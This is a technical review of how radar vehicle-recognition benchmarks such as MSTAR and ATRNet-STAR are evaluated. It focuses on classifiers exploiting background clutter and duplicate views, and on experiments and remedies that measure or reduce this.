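Developers who know the test images can keep adjusting their software until it does well on them, even without intending to cheat. Evaluators guard against this by sequestering the test images, which means keeping them from developers. In the Air Force this became the job of the COMPASE Center, which had supported more than 50 programs since 1999, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *COMPASE* page. The center divides data into training and test sets, installs a developer's software on its own computers and scores the results.

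Test data cannot be sequestered once it is public. By 2004 the public MSTAR site listed 150 papers that had used the images. Anyone developing a new classifier could look at the 15-degree results, change a setting and try again, and even a scrupulous researcher would tend to choose methods that had worked on the same images in earlier papers.

Keeping the test images secret also does not expose a shortcut if they contain the same misleading cue as the training images. To expose it, the evaluators would have to hold back a different kind of image, such as one showing tanks in a field where the training images showed only trucks.

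### Combinations that nobody tests

Captain James Higdon's thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001), sponsored by Timothy Ross, criticized the usual practice of changing one test condition at a time. Testers began with a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward, and collected images from many directions. They turned the turret 30 degrees and collected images again, then turned it back before changing anything else. As a result, Higdon wrote, complex combinations were "seldom, if ever, tested". Mossing and Ross's experiments on combinations were an exception.

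Two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Imagine a recognizer that finds 95% of tanks in the open, 85% under a camouflage net and 80% behind an earth bank. Subtracting both losses from the baseline predicts 70% for a netted tank behind a bank. But suppose the net weakens the tank's bright points, the bank hides its shadow, and the recognizer needs at least one of these cues to work well. It might then find only 40% of tanks hidden both ways. Testing the net and the bank separately would not reveal this drop, and tank crews have good reason to use both together.

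Higdon recommended factorial designs, in which testers try every combination of a chosen set of changes. Testing a net, a bank and a turned turret one at a time takes four conditions: the baseline and each change alone. A full factorial design takes eight. Higdon also proposed testing only a well-chosen fraction of the combinations, such as the baseline and the three pairs of changes, which also takes four conditions.

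Testing only four conditions makes some effects impossible to separate. In those four, the turret is turned whenever exactly one of the other two changes is present, and never otherwise. A tester who sees worse results with the turret turned cannot tell whether the turret or an interaction between the net and the bank caused them. Higdon demonstrated the benefits of the improved designs on simulated test results, which shows that the statistics work but not how strongly conditions interact in a real recognizer.

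Higdon also complained that image descriptions often covered little more than the target type, its state and the general environment. Even in a well-designed test, testers cannot check the influence of a factor that nobody recorded.

Even with good records, the number of conditions soon becomes too large to cover. Four depression angles, twelve turret positions, a hatch open or shut, fuel barrels on or off, five variants and three degrees of obscuration make 2,880 combinations. Imaging each from 72 directions would take 207,360 images, about twelve times the whole public MSTAR release, for one type of vehicle on one piece of ground. Dudgeon called measuring, storing and modeling all the variations in combination "an onerous task indeed", and warned that running software over large data sets may reveal little about situations missing from the data.

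Evaluators therefore have to choose a sample based on their judgment of which conditions matter. They can give more weight to conditions they expect in the field, which helps to estimate average performance, or to unusual ones, which are more likely to expose a failure. Edmund Zelnio, who had helped to write the 1997 paper on extensibility, returned to this problem in 2024 with Garber and colleagues in *Operating condition sampling strategies for evaluating ATR performance*.

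### A test in which the data arrive in sequence

Another way to handle conditions that nobody could sample in advance was to let the recognizer keep learning while in use. In August 2003 the Air Force Research Laboratory released AdaptSAPS, a set of programs that Wise and colleagues described the following year. AdaptSAPS gives a recognizer one MSTAR chip at a time. The recognizer estimates the probability that the chip contains a target, then receives the correct answer and can adjust before the next chip.

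The initial training set is deliberately small, with 72 images of one T-72 at 17 degrees and 72 images of easy clutter such as grass and forest canopy. Ten "missions" of 120 images each follow. The first closely resembles the training data. Later missions add other T-72s, other target types, and clutter that includes small buildings and isolated trees. In the hardest missions, 30% of the images show objects that could be mistaken for targets, including a truck and a bulldozer.

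The score combines two qualities:

(E + (1 − D)) / 2

D is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the system always gives targets higher probabilities than other objects and about 0.5 if it is guessing. E measures how far the system's probabilities are from the actual share of chips that contain targets. If the system gives a group of chips an average probability of 80% and only half of them contain targets, the error for that group is 0.3. Lower scores are better. A system with D at 0.9 and E at 0.1 scores 0.1, while a system that gave every chip a probability of 50% would score roughly 0.3 on a mission where 40% of the chips were targets. Wise and colleagues wanted a separate score for each quarter of a mission, to show whether a system was improving.

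E was a useful addition to ordinary accuracy because an operator gets some warning if a recognizer becomes less confident in unfamiliar conditions, but not if it stays 99% confident while it fails.

The problem set was otherwise easier than its purpose suggests. The missions excluded all depression angles above 17 degrees, and therefore all the articulated vehicles, which the public collection includes only at steeper angles. The feedback was immediate and always correct, as though an analyst had checked every image without a mistake. A system could improve from one quarter to the next and still depend on correct answers that no one would have in wartime. Wise and colleagues acknowledged that the feedback contained no errors and hoped to add realistic ones later. They also pointed out that all the data were public.

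In AdaptSAPS, Wise and colleagues named differences between the two collections as a possible operating condition, but assumed it was not significant and ignored it when they divided the data. They did realize that location could reveal an answer, because they told users not to let a system use the site, time, latitude or longitude recorded in each image file. But the pixels could carry the same information. All the clutter came from the Alabama collection, while the vehicles came from both Alabama and Florida, so a system that learned to recognize Florida ground could rule out clutter without examining the object in the middle of the chip.

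## The MSTAR data set: recognizing vehicles from the ground around them

The vehicles in the standard MSTAR test all stand on flat grass, so telling them apart by the ground takes finer differences than telling Florida from Alabama. In *ATR of Battlefield Targets by SAR*, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) looked for such differences by giving a classifier only part of each image.

They used five classes of vehicle, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Their classifier was a nearest-neighbor one, which stores the training chips, compares each new chip with all of them and copies the label of the closest match. In its plainest form, such a classifier gives a pixel on the grass as much weight as a pixel on the turret.

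| Part of the chip | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Whole chip | 97.9% |
| Vehicle only | 93.6% |
| Shadow only | 58.8% |
| Ground only | 99.4% |

The classifier did best without the vehicle, possibly because the pattern of a vehicle's bright points changes over a few degrees of rotation, while the general look of the grass stays much the same. Since the method only measures similarity, including the vehicle may have made the images harder to match.

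These figures make the 97.9% hard to interpret. Either the vehicle or the ground alone was enough for a high score, so a classifier could have reached 97.9% by relying on either one.

Every MSTAR vehicle sits in the middle of its chip, which also makes recognition easier. When Schumacher and Rosenbach moved the vehicles off center, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 62.5%. This drop supports El-Darymli and colleagues' warning about classifiers tested only on centered chips, though it has little to do with soil or grass.

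They repeated the ground-only test on images that a British radar had recorded for QinetiQ in 2001. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes these images as more realistic than MSTAR's, with vehicles off center and shadows that lack sharp edges. On the QinetiQ images, the ground alone gave between 29% and 65% accuracy. Although 65% is still high, the drop shows that the near-perfect result came from how the MSTAR team collected its images, not from a general property of radar.

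Schumacher and Schiller published a sequel, *Non-Cooperative Target Identification of Battlefield Targets*, in 2005. Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) credits the two papers with showing that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. MSTAR was already the usual benchmark when the two papers came out, and both warned against assuming that its results would hold in real conditions.

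### How the ground came to predict the vehicle

The standard test set shows the same vehicles at the same sites as the training set. If a vehicle stood on one patch of grass throughout the collection, that patch appears with the vehicle's label in both sets, and a classifier can do well on the test by recognizing the patch instead of the vehicle.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how strong this link is. For each image they calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio in decibels:

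SCR = 20 × log₁₀(mean brightness of the vehicle / mean brightness of the ground)

A ratio of 9.3 decibels means that the vehicle is about three times as bright as the ground around it, and 16.7 decibels means almost seven times. These are the averages for five of the ten classes, with ground brightness on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Vehicle | SCR, training | SCR, test | Ground brightness, training | Ground brightness, test |
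|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 9.3 | 9.4 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 9.7 | 10.3 | 0.190 | 0.176 |
| T-72 tank | 11.5 | 12.0 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| T-62 tank | 13.8 | 14.5 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| ZSU-23/4 antiaircraft gun | 16.7 | 17.3 | 0.084 | 0.077 |

The ground around the BTR-70 is about two and a half times as bright as the ground around the ZSU-23/4. Average ground brightness spans more than 7 decibels across the ten classes, but no class's average changes by more than 0.7 decibels between training and test. A classifier could therefore get a useful clue to the vehicle from the brightness of the ground alone.

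Some of that clue may come from the vehicle itself. Li and colleagues used images from MSTAR's official conversion tool, which rescales brightness to a fixed range. If the tool sets the scale by the brightest points in each chip, a highly reflective vehicle will make its surroundings look darker. The signal-to-clutter ratio is ambiguous in the same way because it depends on the vehicle as much as on the ground.

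The grass can differ too. Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect how it reflects radar, even when every scene is a flat grassland. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) mentions "substantial metadata" and images from multiple locations in the public release. But according to Shaya, the collection details that might explain the link between ground and vehicle are not public. People outside the program therefore cannot tell whether the BTR-70 stood on drier soil or in longer grass, or whether a step in the processing produced the difference.

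### Information, use and harm

Critics of MSTAR results tend to conflate three claims: that the ground contains information about the vehicle's class, that a network trained on whole chips uses that information, and that using it makes the network less accurate on other ground. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network might not use the information in the background, and one that did could still have learned enough about the vehicle to classify it accurately without that information.

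Researchers can test whether the ground around a vehicle contains information that identifies it by training and testing a classifier on the ground alone, as Schumacher and Rosenbach did. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did the same with a convolutional network in their 2018 paper, *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, and Shaya reports that the network reached over 40% accuracy.

Such a result could arise in two ways even if the grass carried no information about the vehicle's class. A hole cut along the vehicle's outline reveals its size and shape. Radar energy can also bounce between the vehicle and the soil, leaving traces of the vehicle outside its outline. Both explanations became much less likely when Shaya blanked out the same large square in every chip and a modern network still identified 73% of the vehicles, out of ten types, from the thin frame that remained. The finding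 that the ground contains class information is about as well established as anything in this literature.

Showing that an ordinary network uses the information is harder, because the test has to examine a network trained on whole chips. Heiligers and Huizing tried this in 2018, in *On the Importance of Visual Explanation and Segmentation for SAR ATR Using Deep Learning*. They applied Grad-CAM, a technique for drawing heat maps, to a network with 97.6% accuracy. Shaya reports that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. The clutter was not needed for this level of accuracy, since Heiligers and Huizing obtained 97.2% with only the segmented vehicle as input.

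Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) also used Grad-CAM, along with two other explanation methods, on a network trained on MSTAR, but they concluded that the network classified only by the vehicle and that "the clutter plays no role in it".

Both teams could be right, because they examined different networks. The disagreement may also reflect a weakness of heat maps, which show where a network responds but not what it responds to. If a network measures how much the vehicle stands out from the grass, the heat map might highlight the vehicle, even though the network's answer would change if the vehicle were on brighter grass.

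A more direct test is to change the image and see how the network's answer changes. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues blacked out regions of the test images shown to a network trained on ordinary MSTAR chips. They located the regions with SARbake, a public set of outlines for the vehicles and shadows in MSTAR.

| Regions left visible | Correct answers |
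|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and ground | 98% |
| Vehicle and ground | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Removing the ground lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle. But blanking pixels also creates an input unlike anything the network saw in training, since no MSTAR vehicle is surrounded by pure black, so the result doesn't show that the network depended on the two about equally. The effect of the unfamiliar input could be large. The network scored only 34% on the vehicle alone, while Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2% from the vehicle alone, so the vehicle pixels contained information that a network trained on whole chips could not use in that form.

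Belloni and colleagues recognized the problem, noting that blacking out the shadow changes the image least because it is already dark. They suggested that later work fill the gaps with values typical of clutter.

The results for individual vehicles are easier to interpret than the averages. With only the ground visible, the network correctly identified 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks and 70% of the BTR-70s, but none of the T-62s, T-72s or bulldozers. The truck result is probably misleading. Belloni and colleagues suspected that the network might answer "ZIL" whenever it was unsure, in which case it would identify every truck correctly even from a blank image. The ground-only average for the other nine classes is about 14%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten.

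The BTR-70 is a better case, because the network identified 98% of them from the vehicle and ground together, 70% from the ground alone, and only 6% from the vehicle alone. Li and colleagues found that the BTR-70 also stood on the brightest ground of the ten vehicles. Belloni and colleagues then slid a black square, 11 pixels wide, across the images. Covering parts of the BTR-70 or the BRDM-2 did less harm than covering the surroundings. The square leaves most of each image unchanged, so unfamiliar input is a weaker explanation for this result.

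They ran the same test on a network trained without augmentation, that is, without randomly shifting the vehicles within the chip. That network seemed to rely on the background for four vehicles instead of two. Shifting therefore reduced the reliance on background, as expected from Gwern's argument about modern training, but did not eliminate it.

To show that the habit does harm, researchers have to put the vehicles on different ground. Geng and colleagues did this with software. They cut 1,159 chips of grass, trees, streams, roads, parking lots and small buildings from MSTAR's scenes without targets, and split 175 of them into separate pools for training and testing. Then they used the SARbake outlines to keep each vehicle and its shadow, and replaced everything else with the new backgrounds.

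Four networks trained on the original images of five vehicles scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the original test images. On test images with new clutter, three of them fell to about 55% and the smallest to 39%. When Geng and colleagues also trained the networks on images with swapped clutter, accuracy recovered to between 87% and 97.5%. When they put each training vehicle on two different backgrounds, accuracy rose to between 92.5% and 98.4%.

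The recovery shows that the altered images still contained enough of the vehicle to identify it, so the original networks failed because of what they had learned. Filling the gaps with real radar clutter also makes this a fairer test than blacking them out.

This experiment still doesn't separate reliance on the old grass from errors caused by the new backgrounds, which included buildings and trees. Even if a network had never used the grass, a bright wall beside a tank could cause it to misclassify the tank. A better experiment would put the T-72 on the BTR-70's grass. If the network then classified the tank as a BTR-70, the grass would clearly be responsible, whereas a random mixture of errors would suggest that the cut-and-paste had only disrupted classification.

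Geng and colleagues came closer to isolating one cue in a smaller experiment with three vehicles. The ground around the BRDM-2 was visibly brighter than the ground around the 2S1 howitzer. A network scored 97.2% on the ordinary pictures but 65.3% on versions with balanced contrast. When trained on balanced pictures from the start, it averaged 88.5%. They concluded that the network had learned to associate brightness with the BRDM-2. The results are consistent with this, but balancing the contrast of a whole picture also changes how the vehicle looks.

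### Dividing the credit among the regions

All these experiments have trouble assigning responsibility when a network uses regions together. If it compares the vehicle with the ground, removing either one destroys the comparison, so each appears responsible for the whole loss. Li and colleagues addressed this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

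The "members" are the vehicle, the shadow and the ground. For any set S of visible regions, v(S) is the network's score for the correct class, taken before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues filled the hidden regions with random noise. The Shapley value of region i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other regions, including the empty set, |S| is the number of regions in S, and n is 3. The second bracket is the amount that region i adds when the regions in S are already visible. The first is a weight. With three regions it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one region, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

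Suppose a network gives these invented scores to an image of a tank:

| Visible regions | Score for "tank" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Vehicle | 4 |
| Ground | 3 |
| Shadow | 1 |
| Vehicle and ground | 10 |
| Vehicle and shadow | 6 |
| Ground and shadow | 4 |
| All three | 12 |

The ground adds 3 when nothing else is visible, 6 when the vehicle is visible (from 4 to 10), 3 when the shadow is visible (from 1 to 4), and 6 when both are (from 6 to 12). Its Shapley value is

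3/3 + 6/6 + 3/6 + 6/3 = 4.5

The same calculation gives 6 for the vehicle and 1.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 12, the full score, so the ground's share is 4.5/12, or 37.5%. The ground would have received 3 points if tested alone and 6 if measured by removing it from the full image. Its Shapley value falls between these because it averages the ground's contribution over every order in which the regions could be added.

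The example also contains an interaction, because the vehicle and ground together score 10, 3 more than the sum of their separate scores. Li and colleagues measured these interactions too. In A-ConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, the interaction between vehicle and ground was almost three times as large as that of any other pair.

They calculated the shares for eight networks in the standard ten-class test, five of which are listed here. The last two columns come from a follow-up experiment in which Li and colleagues changed the brightness of the ground in the training images.

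| Network | Parameters | Ground's share | Test accuracy | Ground's share, altered training | Test accuracy, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 million | 36% | 95.7% | 7% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 million | 27% | 97.2% | 11% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 million | 31% | 92.8% | 24% | 77.6% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 38% | 98.0% | 36% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 million | 50% | 98.2% | 45% | 95.2% |

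Of the eight networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny relied most on the ground and least on the vehicle, which had a share of 27%. It also had the highest test score, so anyone choosing a network by its accuracy on MSTAR would have picked it.

In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's own contribution was negative for the four vehicles with the lowest signal-to-clutter ratios, including the BTR-70 and the BRDM-2. On average, replacing the vehicle with noise made the network more likely to give the right answer. The ground's share rose early in training and then declined, which suggests that the network learned differences between backgrounds first.

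In the follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether brightness was the cue. For each training image, they chose a new signal-to-clutter ratio at random from a range such as 11 to 14 decibels, then scaled the brightness of the ground to produce that ratio. Lowering the ratio of a ZSU-23/4 image from 16.7 to 12.7 decibels, for example, would brighten its ground by about 58%, since 10^(4/20) is 1.58. Brightness could then no longer separate the classes in training, but the texture of the ground was unchanged.

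A-ConvNet's use of the ground nearly disappeared, so it had probably been relying on brightness, while ConvNeXt-Tiny's use of it hardly changed. Li and colleagues infer that large networks memorize the texture of the clutter, such as the spacing and arrangement of the bright specks. That is plausible, but the networks differed in more than size. The larger ones had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and Li and colleagues found that without this pretraining ConvNeXt-Tiny relied on the ground even more and scored just 55% on the test.

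A share of 50% does not mean that half of the network's answers depend on the grass. Random noise in place of the ground is as unfamiliar to the network as black pixels, and either replacement also removes the contrast that marks the vehicle's edge, which a sound recognizer could properly use. The brightness experiment is stronger evidence than the shares because it changed the real cue and left the picture otherwise natural. It is convincing evidence, at least for A-ConvNet, that a network trained on whole chips uses the ground.

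### Attempts to remove the ground's influence

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list the link between background and class among MSTAR's major flaws. They note that many researchers try to reduce this link by cropping the chips more tightly or separating the vehicle from its background. But crop sizes vary between papers and some ground usually remains, so scores are hard to compare and may still partly depend on the background.

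The most obvious remedy is complete segmentation, in which the network is given only the vehicle's pixels, both in training and in use. Schumacher and Rosenbach's 93.6% and Heiligers and Huizing's 97.2% suggest that this lowers accuracy only slightly. However, it requires an outline of the vehicle. SARbake's outlines come from projecting three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles onto the image. Making one requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the recognizer is supposed to determine, and the outline then reveals the vehicle's shape. Software that finds the outline from the image alone would avoid this, but it can cut off parts of the vehicle, and it might do so more often on cluttered ground than on MSTAR's grass.

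Swapping the clutter in training requires vehicle outlines only for the training images. It works because the ground no longer predicts the label if every type of vehicle appears on every type of ground. Geng and colleagues' recovery to above 90% for most networks is the best result for any of these remedies, since it was measured on backgrounds absent from training. But the training and test backgrounds came from the same set of scenes, recorded by the same radar. The software also pasted vehicles onto ground where they had never stood, so the images lack the radar reflections that would bounce between a real tank in a parking lot and the pavement, and perhaps a nearby wall.

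Contrastive methods pursue the same goal through the network's internal representations, usually by showing the network two versions of one vehicle with different clutter and penalizing it for representing them differently. Peng and colleagues proposed such a method for radar in 2023, in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR ATR*. Shaya notes that this study, like all the others that tried to remove the bias, used MSTAR.

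Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, took a more theoretical route. In their account, a network extracts some features from the vehicle and others from the background, and both affect its answer. They want the answer to depend on the vehicle's features alone, so they add a second network that assigns a weight to each feature. Training minimizes

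L = L₁ + λ × L₂

where L₁ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, L₂ is the same penalty calculated after the weights have been applied, and λ sets the balance between them. Dong and colleagues expect the weights to strengthen the vehicle's features and suppress the background's.

On the standard test, accuracy rose from 92.8% to 98.6% for VGG16, a widely used network, and by smaller amounts for three others. When the training images were taken at 17 degrees and the test images at 30, VGG16's accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.4%.

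These gains do not show that the method removed a background shortcut. Neither penalty distinguishes background features from vehicle features. Both penalties favor correct labels, so if the grass predicts the label in the training images, the second network can satisfy them by giving weight to the grass just as well as to the turret. The added network is also a VGG16, so the improved system has far more capacity than the original.

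The standard test is a poor place to look for an improvement because the shortcut works there. A network that stops using it should do no better and may do worse. When Li and colleagues randomized the brightness of the ground, all eight networks relied on the ground less, and all eight lost 3 to 15 points of accuracy on the standard test. A researcher who hoped to publish a record score on MSTAR would have had good reason to keep the shortcut.

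Dong and colleagues have evidence that the background can lower accuracy even on MSTAR. They trained two networks on chips cropped to different sizes, and accuracy fell as the crops included more of the surroundings. This is compatible with Schumacher and Rosenbach's 99.4%, because the training set has fewer than 3,000 images and a deep network given more ground has more accidental detail to memorize, even if the ground also contains a real clue to the label.

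In another test, they trained VGG16 on four vehicles, including the T-72 with serial number 132, and tested it on five other T-72s. They presented this as a test of variants, but the ground also changed for four of the five test tanks. Those four come from the Florida collection, while number 132 and the fifth test tank, S7, come from the Alabama collection.

| Test tank | Collection | VGG16 | VGG16 with the added penalty |
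|---|---|---|---|
| S7 | Alabama | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| A32 | Florida | 88.5% | 96.0% |
| A62 | Florida | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| A63 | Florida | 94.9% | 96.7% |
| A64 | Florida | 92.8% | 95.6% |

VGG16 did worst on the tank from Alabama, which presumably differed from number 132 in its fittings or condition. If the network had depended heavily on the Alabama ground, it should have done worst on the Florida tanks. Dong and colleagues' penalty helped more on the Florida tanks than on S7, as it should if it made the network less dependent on the training ground.

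This is weak evidence against the strongest criticism, that MSTAR networks recognize only the grass. Every test image showed a T-72, so a network that labeled anything on Florida ground a T-72 would have scored 100% on the four Florida tanks. A convincing test needs several types of vehicle on the same unfamiliar ground, so that a network cannot identify the vehicle from the ground.

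## ATRNet-STAR: a larger data set with the same background problem

ATRNet-STAR, a data set meant to replace MSTAR, has radar images of the same types of vehicle in several places, so researchers can train a network on images from some places and test it on images from others. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology first posted the work in January 2025 and last revised it in January 2026. They knew about MSTAR's "pseudo-correlation between target and background" and wanted more realistic surroundings.

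All 40 vehicle types are civilian: 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. A drone with X-band and Ku-band radar antennas circled each site at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The resolution is 12 to 15 centimeters, about twice as fine as MSTAR's.

ATRNet-STAR has five scenes. Sand and bare soil provide a plain background. In the city, factory and woodland scenes, buildings and trees hide parts of some vehicles and add their own echoes to those of others. Only 11 of the 40 vehicle types appear in the woodland and on the bare soil. Unlike in MSTAR, the vehicle sits at a random distance from the center of the chip.

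Liu and colleagues divided the images into training and test sets in seven ways. Two of these official splits keep conditions similar between training and test, and five change one condition. The last two columns give the accuracy they measured for ConvNeXt, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and SARATR-X, pretrained on radar images.

| Split | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
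|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC-40 | Random 70% | Remaining 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| SOC-50 | A smaller sample, plus MSTAR's ten types | Similar images | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Scene | Sand, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Depression | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Azimuth | Vehicle headings of 0–60° | All other headings | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Band | X | Ku | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarization | One polarization | The other three | 83.1% | 84.6% |

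Liu and colleagues concluded that the two networks handle a change of band or polarization very well, and that nothing they tried handles a change of scene or angle. The second conclusion is sound, but the first is less certain because of how the data set counts its images.

### One view, eight images

Liu and colleagues' total of 194,324 images includes two versions of each radar image. The slant-range version measures distance along the radar's line of sight, and the ground-range version projects the image onto the ground. There are 97,375 ground-range chips and 96,949 slant-range chips. The counts differ slightly because the labelers marked the two versions separately. The data set's Chinese manual, *ATRNet-STAR-1.0使用说明* (2025), confirms that the training and test sets of SOC-40 together make up the entire release.

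Even the 97,375 chips include most views four times, once in each polarization. The radar sends out horizontal or vertical waves and records the horizontal or vertical part of the echo, which gives four combinations. In the sand scene, 40 types, 12 headings, 4 depression angles and 2 bands make 3,840 views. Four polarizations of each would make 15,360 chips, the number of ground-range chips in the scene.

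The whole data set has 24,361 ground-range chips in the most common polarization (horizontal transmit and receive), so it has about that many separate views. Liu and colleagues count 14,557 images in MSTAR, all in a single polarization. Counted by view, ATRNet-STAR is therefore about 1.7 times as large as MSTAR, not 13 times, and its main advantage is variety.

The repetition affects the standard split, SOC-40, which assigns chips to training or testing at random. If the assignment ignored polarization, the chance that at least one of a test chip's three counterparts is in the training set is

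1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

The counterparts show the same vehicle, on the same spot, from the same direction. Two of the four polarizations (horizontal out and vertical back, and the reverse) should be almost identical, apart from noise and any difference in the random offset. In the city, where the headings are only 5 degrees apart, a test chip may also have near-duplicates from neighboring headings. Shaya gives this as a reason never to divide the chips at random. It uses the official splits unchanged, but one of them, SOC-40, is itself random.

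The polarization split has the same weakness by design, since nearly every test image shows a view that is also in the training set. The band split also uses the same vehicle types, scenes and angles for training and testing. A network could do well on both splits by recognizing a particular vehicle in a particular spot. The scores of 83% to 89% therefore do not show that it could recognize a vehicle in a new band or polarization at a different location.

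### Removing the vehicle

Shaya tested how much of the accuracy depends on the vehicle, using ConvNeXt-Small, a network pretrained on photographs. Shaya set a square around the vehicle to zero for a background-only test, and everything outside the square to zero for a target-only test. The square was the same size in every chip, to hide the vehicle's size. Shaya trained and tested each network on images with the same masking, so the black regions were familiar to it, unlike in Belloni and colleagues' experiment.

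The off-center vehicles in ATRNet-STAR created another possible clue. The square follows the vehicle, so if some types tended to appear in a certain part of the chip, the square's position could reveal the type. Shaya checked this with a mask-position control, in which the network receives only a map of which pixels are visible, with no radar image.

| Input | MSTAR, ten types | ATRNet-STAR, SOC-40 |
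|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Vehicle square only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Position of the hole only | Not needed | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

These are averages over three training runs. The whole-chip score on ATRNet-STAR is below the official 96.0% because Shaya trained on at most 800 chips of each type. The position of the hole contains a little information about the type, but far too little to explain the 63.3%.

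The MSTAR figure of 73.3% comes from chips 128 pixels wide with a 96-pixel-wide hole. Shrinking the hole to 64 pixels raised the score only to 74.9%, so the useful information is spread through the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle. The effect is not limited to large pretrained networks. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 80.6% on whole chips, 61.8% with the 96-pixel hole, and 39.9% when only an 8-pixel border remained.

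A likely explanation for the 63.3% background-only score on ATRNet-STAR is that the vehicles mostly stayed in place. Liu and colleagues write that they did not move them often because of the time and cost. As in MSTAR, a network can then recognize each vehicle by the spot where it stood, even if the ground under the buses is generally similar to the ground under the cars. But MSTAR's test images at least come from a different depression angle than its training images, so we cannot tell from the two background-only scores which data set has the worse background problem.

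Some of the 63.3% may also come from the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a car 1.5 meters high casts a shadow 5.6 meters long, which is about 37 to 47 pixels at 12 to 15 centimeters per pixel, measured from the car. Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide, so it extended only 40 pixels from the car's center, and the end of the shadow could lie outside it. A shadow's length depends on the vehicle's height, and Heiligers and Huizing obtained 77.0% on MSTAR from shadows alone. But shadows probably explain only a small part of the score on ATRNet-STAR, because about half the test images are at 45 or 60 degrees, where a car's shadow fits inside the square. Scoring the background-only network separately at each angle would show how much the shadows matter.

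### Testing in new scenes

In the official scene split, a network trains on sand and bare-soil scenes and is tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. Shaya repeated the masking experiments on this split. The middle column gives accuracy on the tenth of the training chips that Shaya held back.

| Input | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle square only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
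| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Position of the hole only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

The background was almost useless in the new scenes, where it helped the network little more than the position of the hole did. Removing it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. Accuracy rose in all three scenes, but least in the woodland (20.0% to 23.9%). With that one change, an ordinary network came close to the best official result for networks that use only brightness, HDANet's 33.6%. HDANet learns to outline the vehicle as part of its training.

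Liu and colleagues suspected that background clutter caused the drop in accuracy, and Shaya presents the masking result as a direct measurement of that effect. But masking everything outside a square around the vehicle recovered only 8 points of the 74-point drop. Accuracy still fell 64 points with the mask, so either the background left inside the square causes much of the loss or most of the loss has another cause.

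The square covers 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels, while the median box around a vehicle covers 45 × 45 = 2,025, so about two thirds of a typical "target-only" image is ground or shadow. If a classifier can identify three quarters of the vehicles in the training scenes from the ground outside the square, it can probably identify many of them from the ground inside it too. Repeating the experiment with smaller squares would test this. If accuracy in the new scenes rose as the squares shrank, the remaining ground would be a major cause.

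The vehicles themselves also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues show the same SUV from the same angle in several scenes, and its radar signature changes noticeably. No treatment of the background can restore an echo that a wall has blocked. But ordinary networks score well below the limit that blocked echoes impose. In the woodland, HDANet scored 27.6% and ConvNeXt 4.2% on the same test images, so those images contain far more usable information than ConvNeXt found.

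The starting figure of 96.8% is probably too high as well. A tenth of the chips were held back at random, so nearly every one of them has a counterpart in another polarization among the training chips. The sand scene has only 96 views of each type, and a network can learn those views without learning to recognize the vehicle from other directions. Some of the 74 points would therefore probably disappear if Shaya tested the network in the same sand on headings held back from training in all four polarizations.

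The drone also imaged vehicles every 5 degrees in the city but only every 30 degrees elsewhere, so about five in six city images should show a heading absent from the training set. The missing headings are unlikely to explain much of the loss, because the factory images are also 30 degrees apart and the network did almost as badly there (23.9%, against 22.2% in the city).

Even the 8-point gain could come partly from better contrast rather than from the loss of a misleading cue. Shaya adjusted the contrast of each chip using the 1st and 99th percentiles of brightness among its visible pixels. A bright wall that fills more than 1% of the chip, or 164 pixels, would set the top of the scale and make the vehicle look dimmer. Masking the wall would restore the vehicle's contrast. Shaya could separate the two effects by adjusting whole chips with the percentiles of the square alone.

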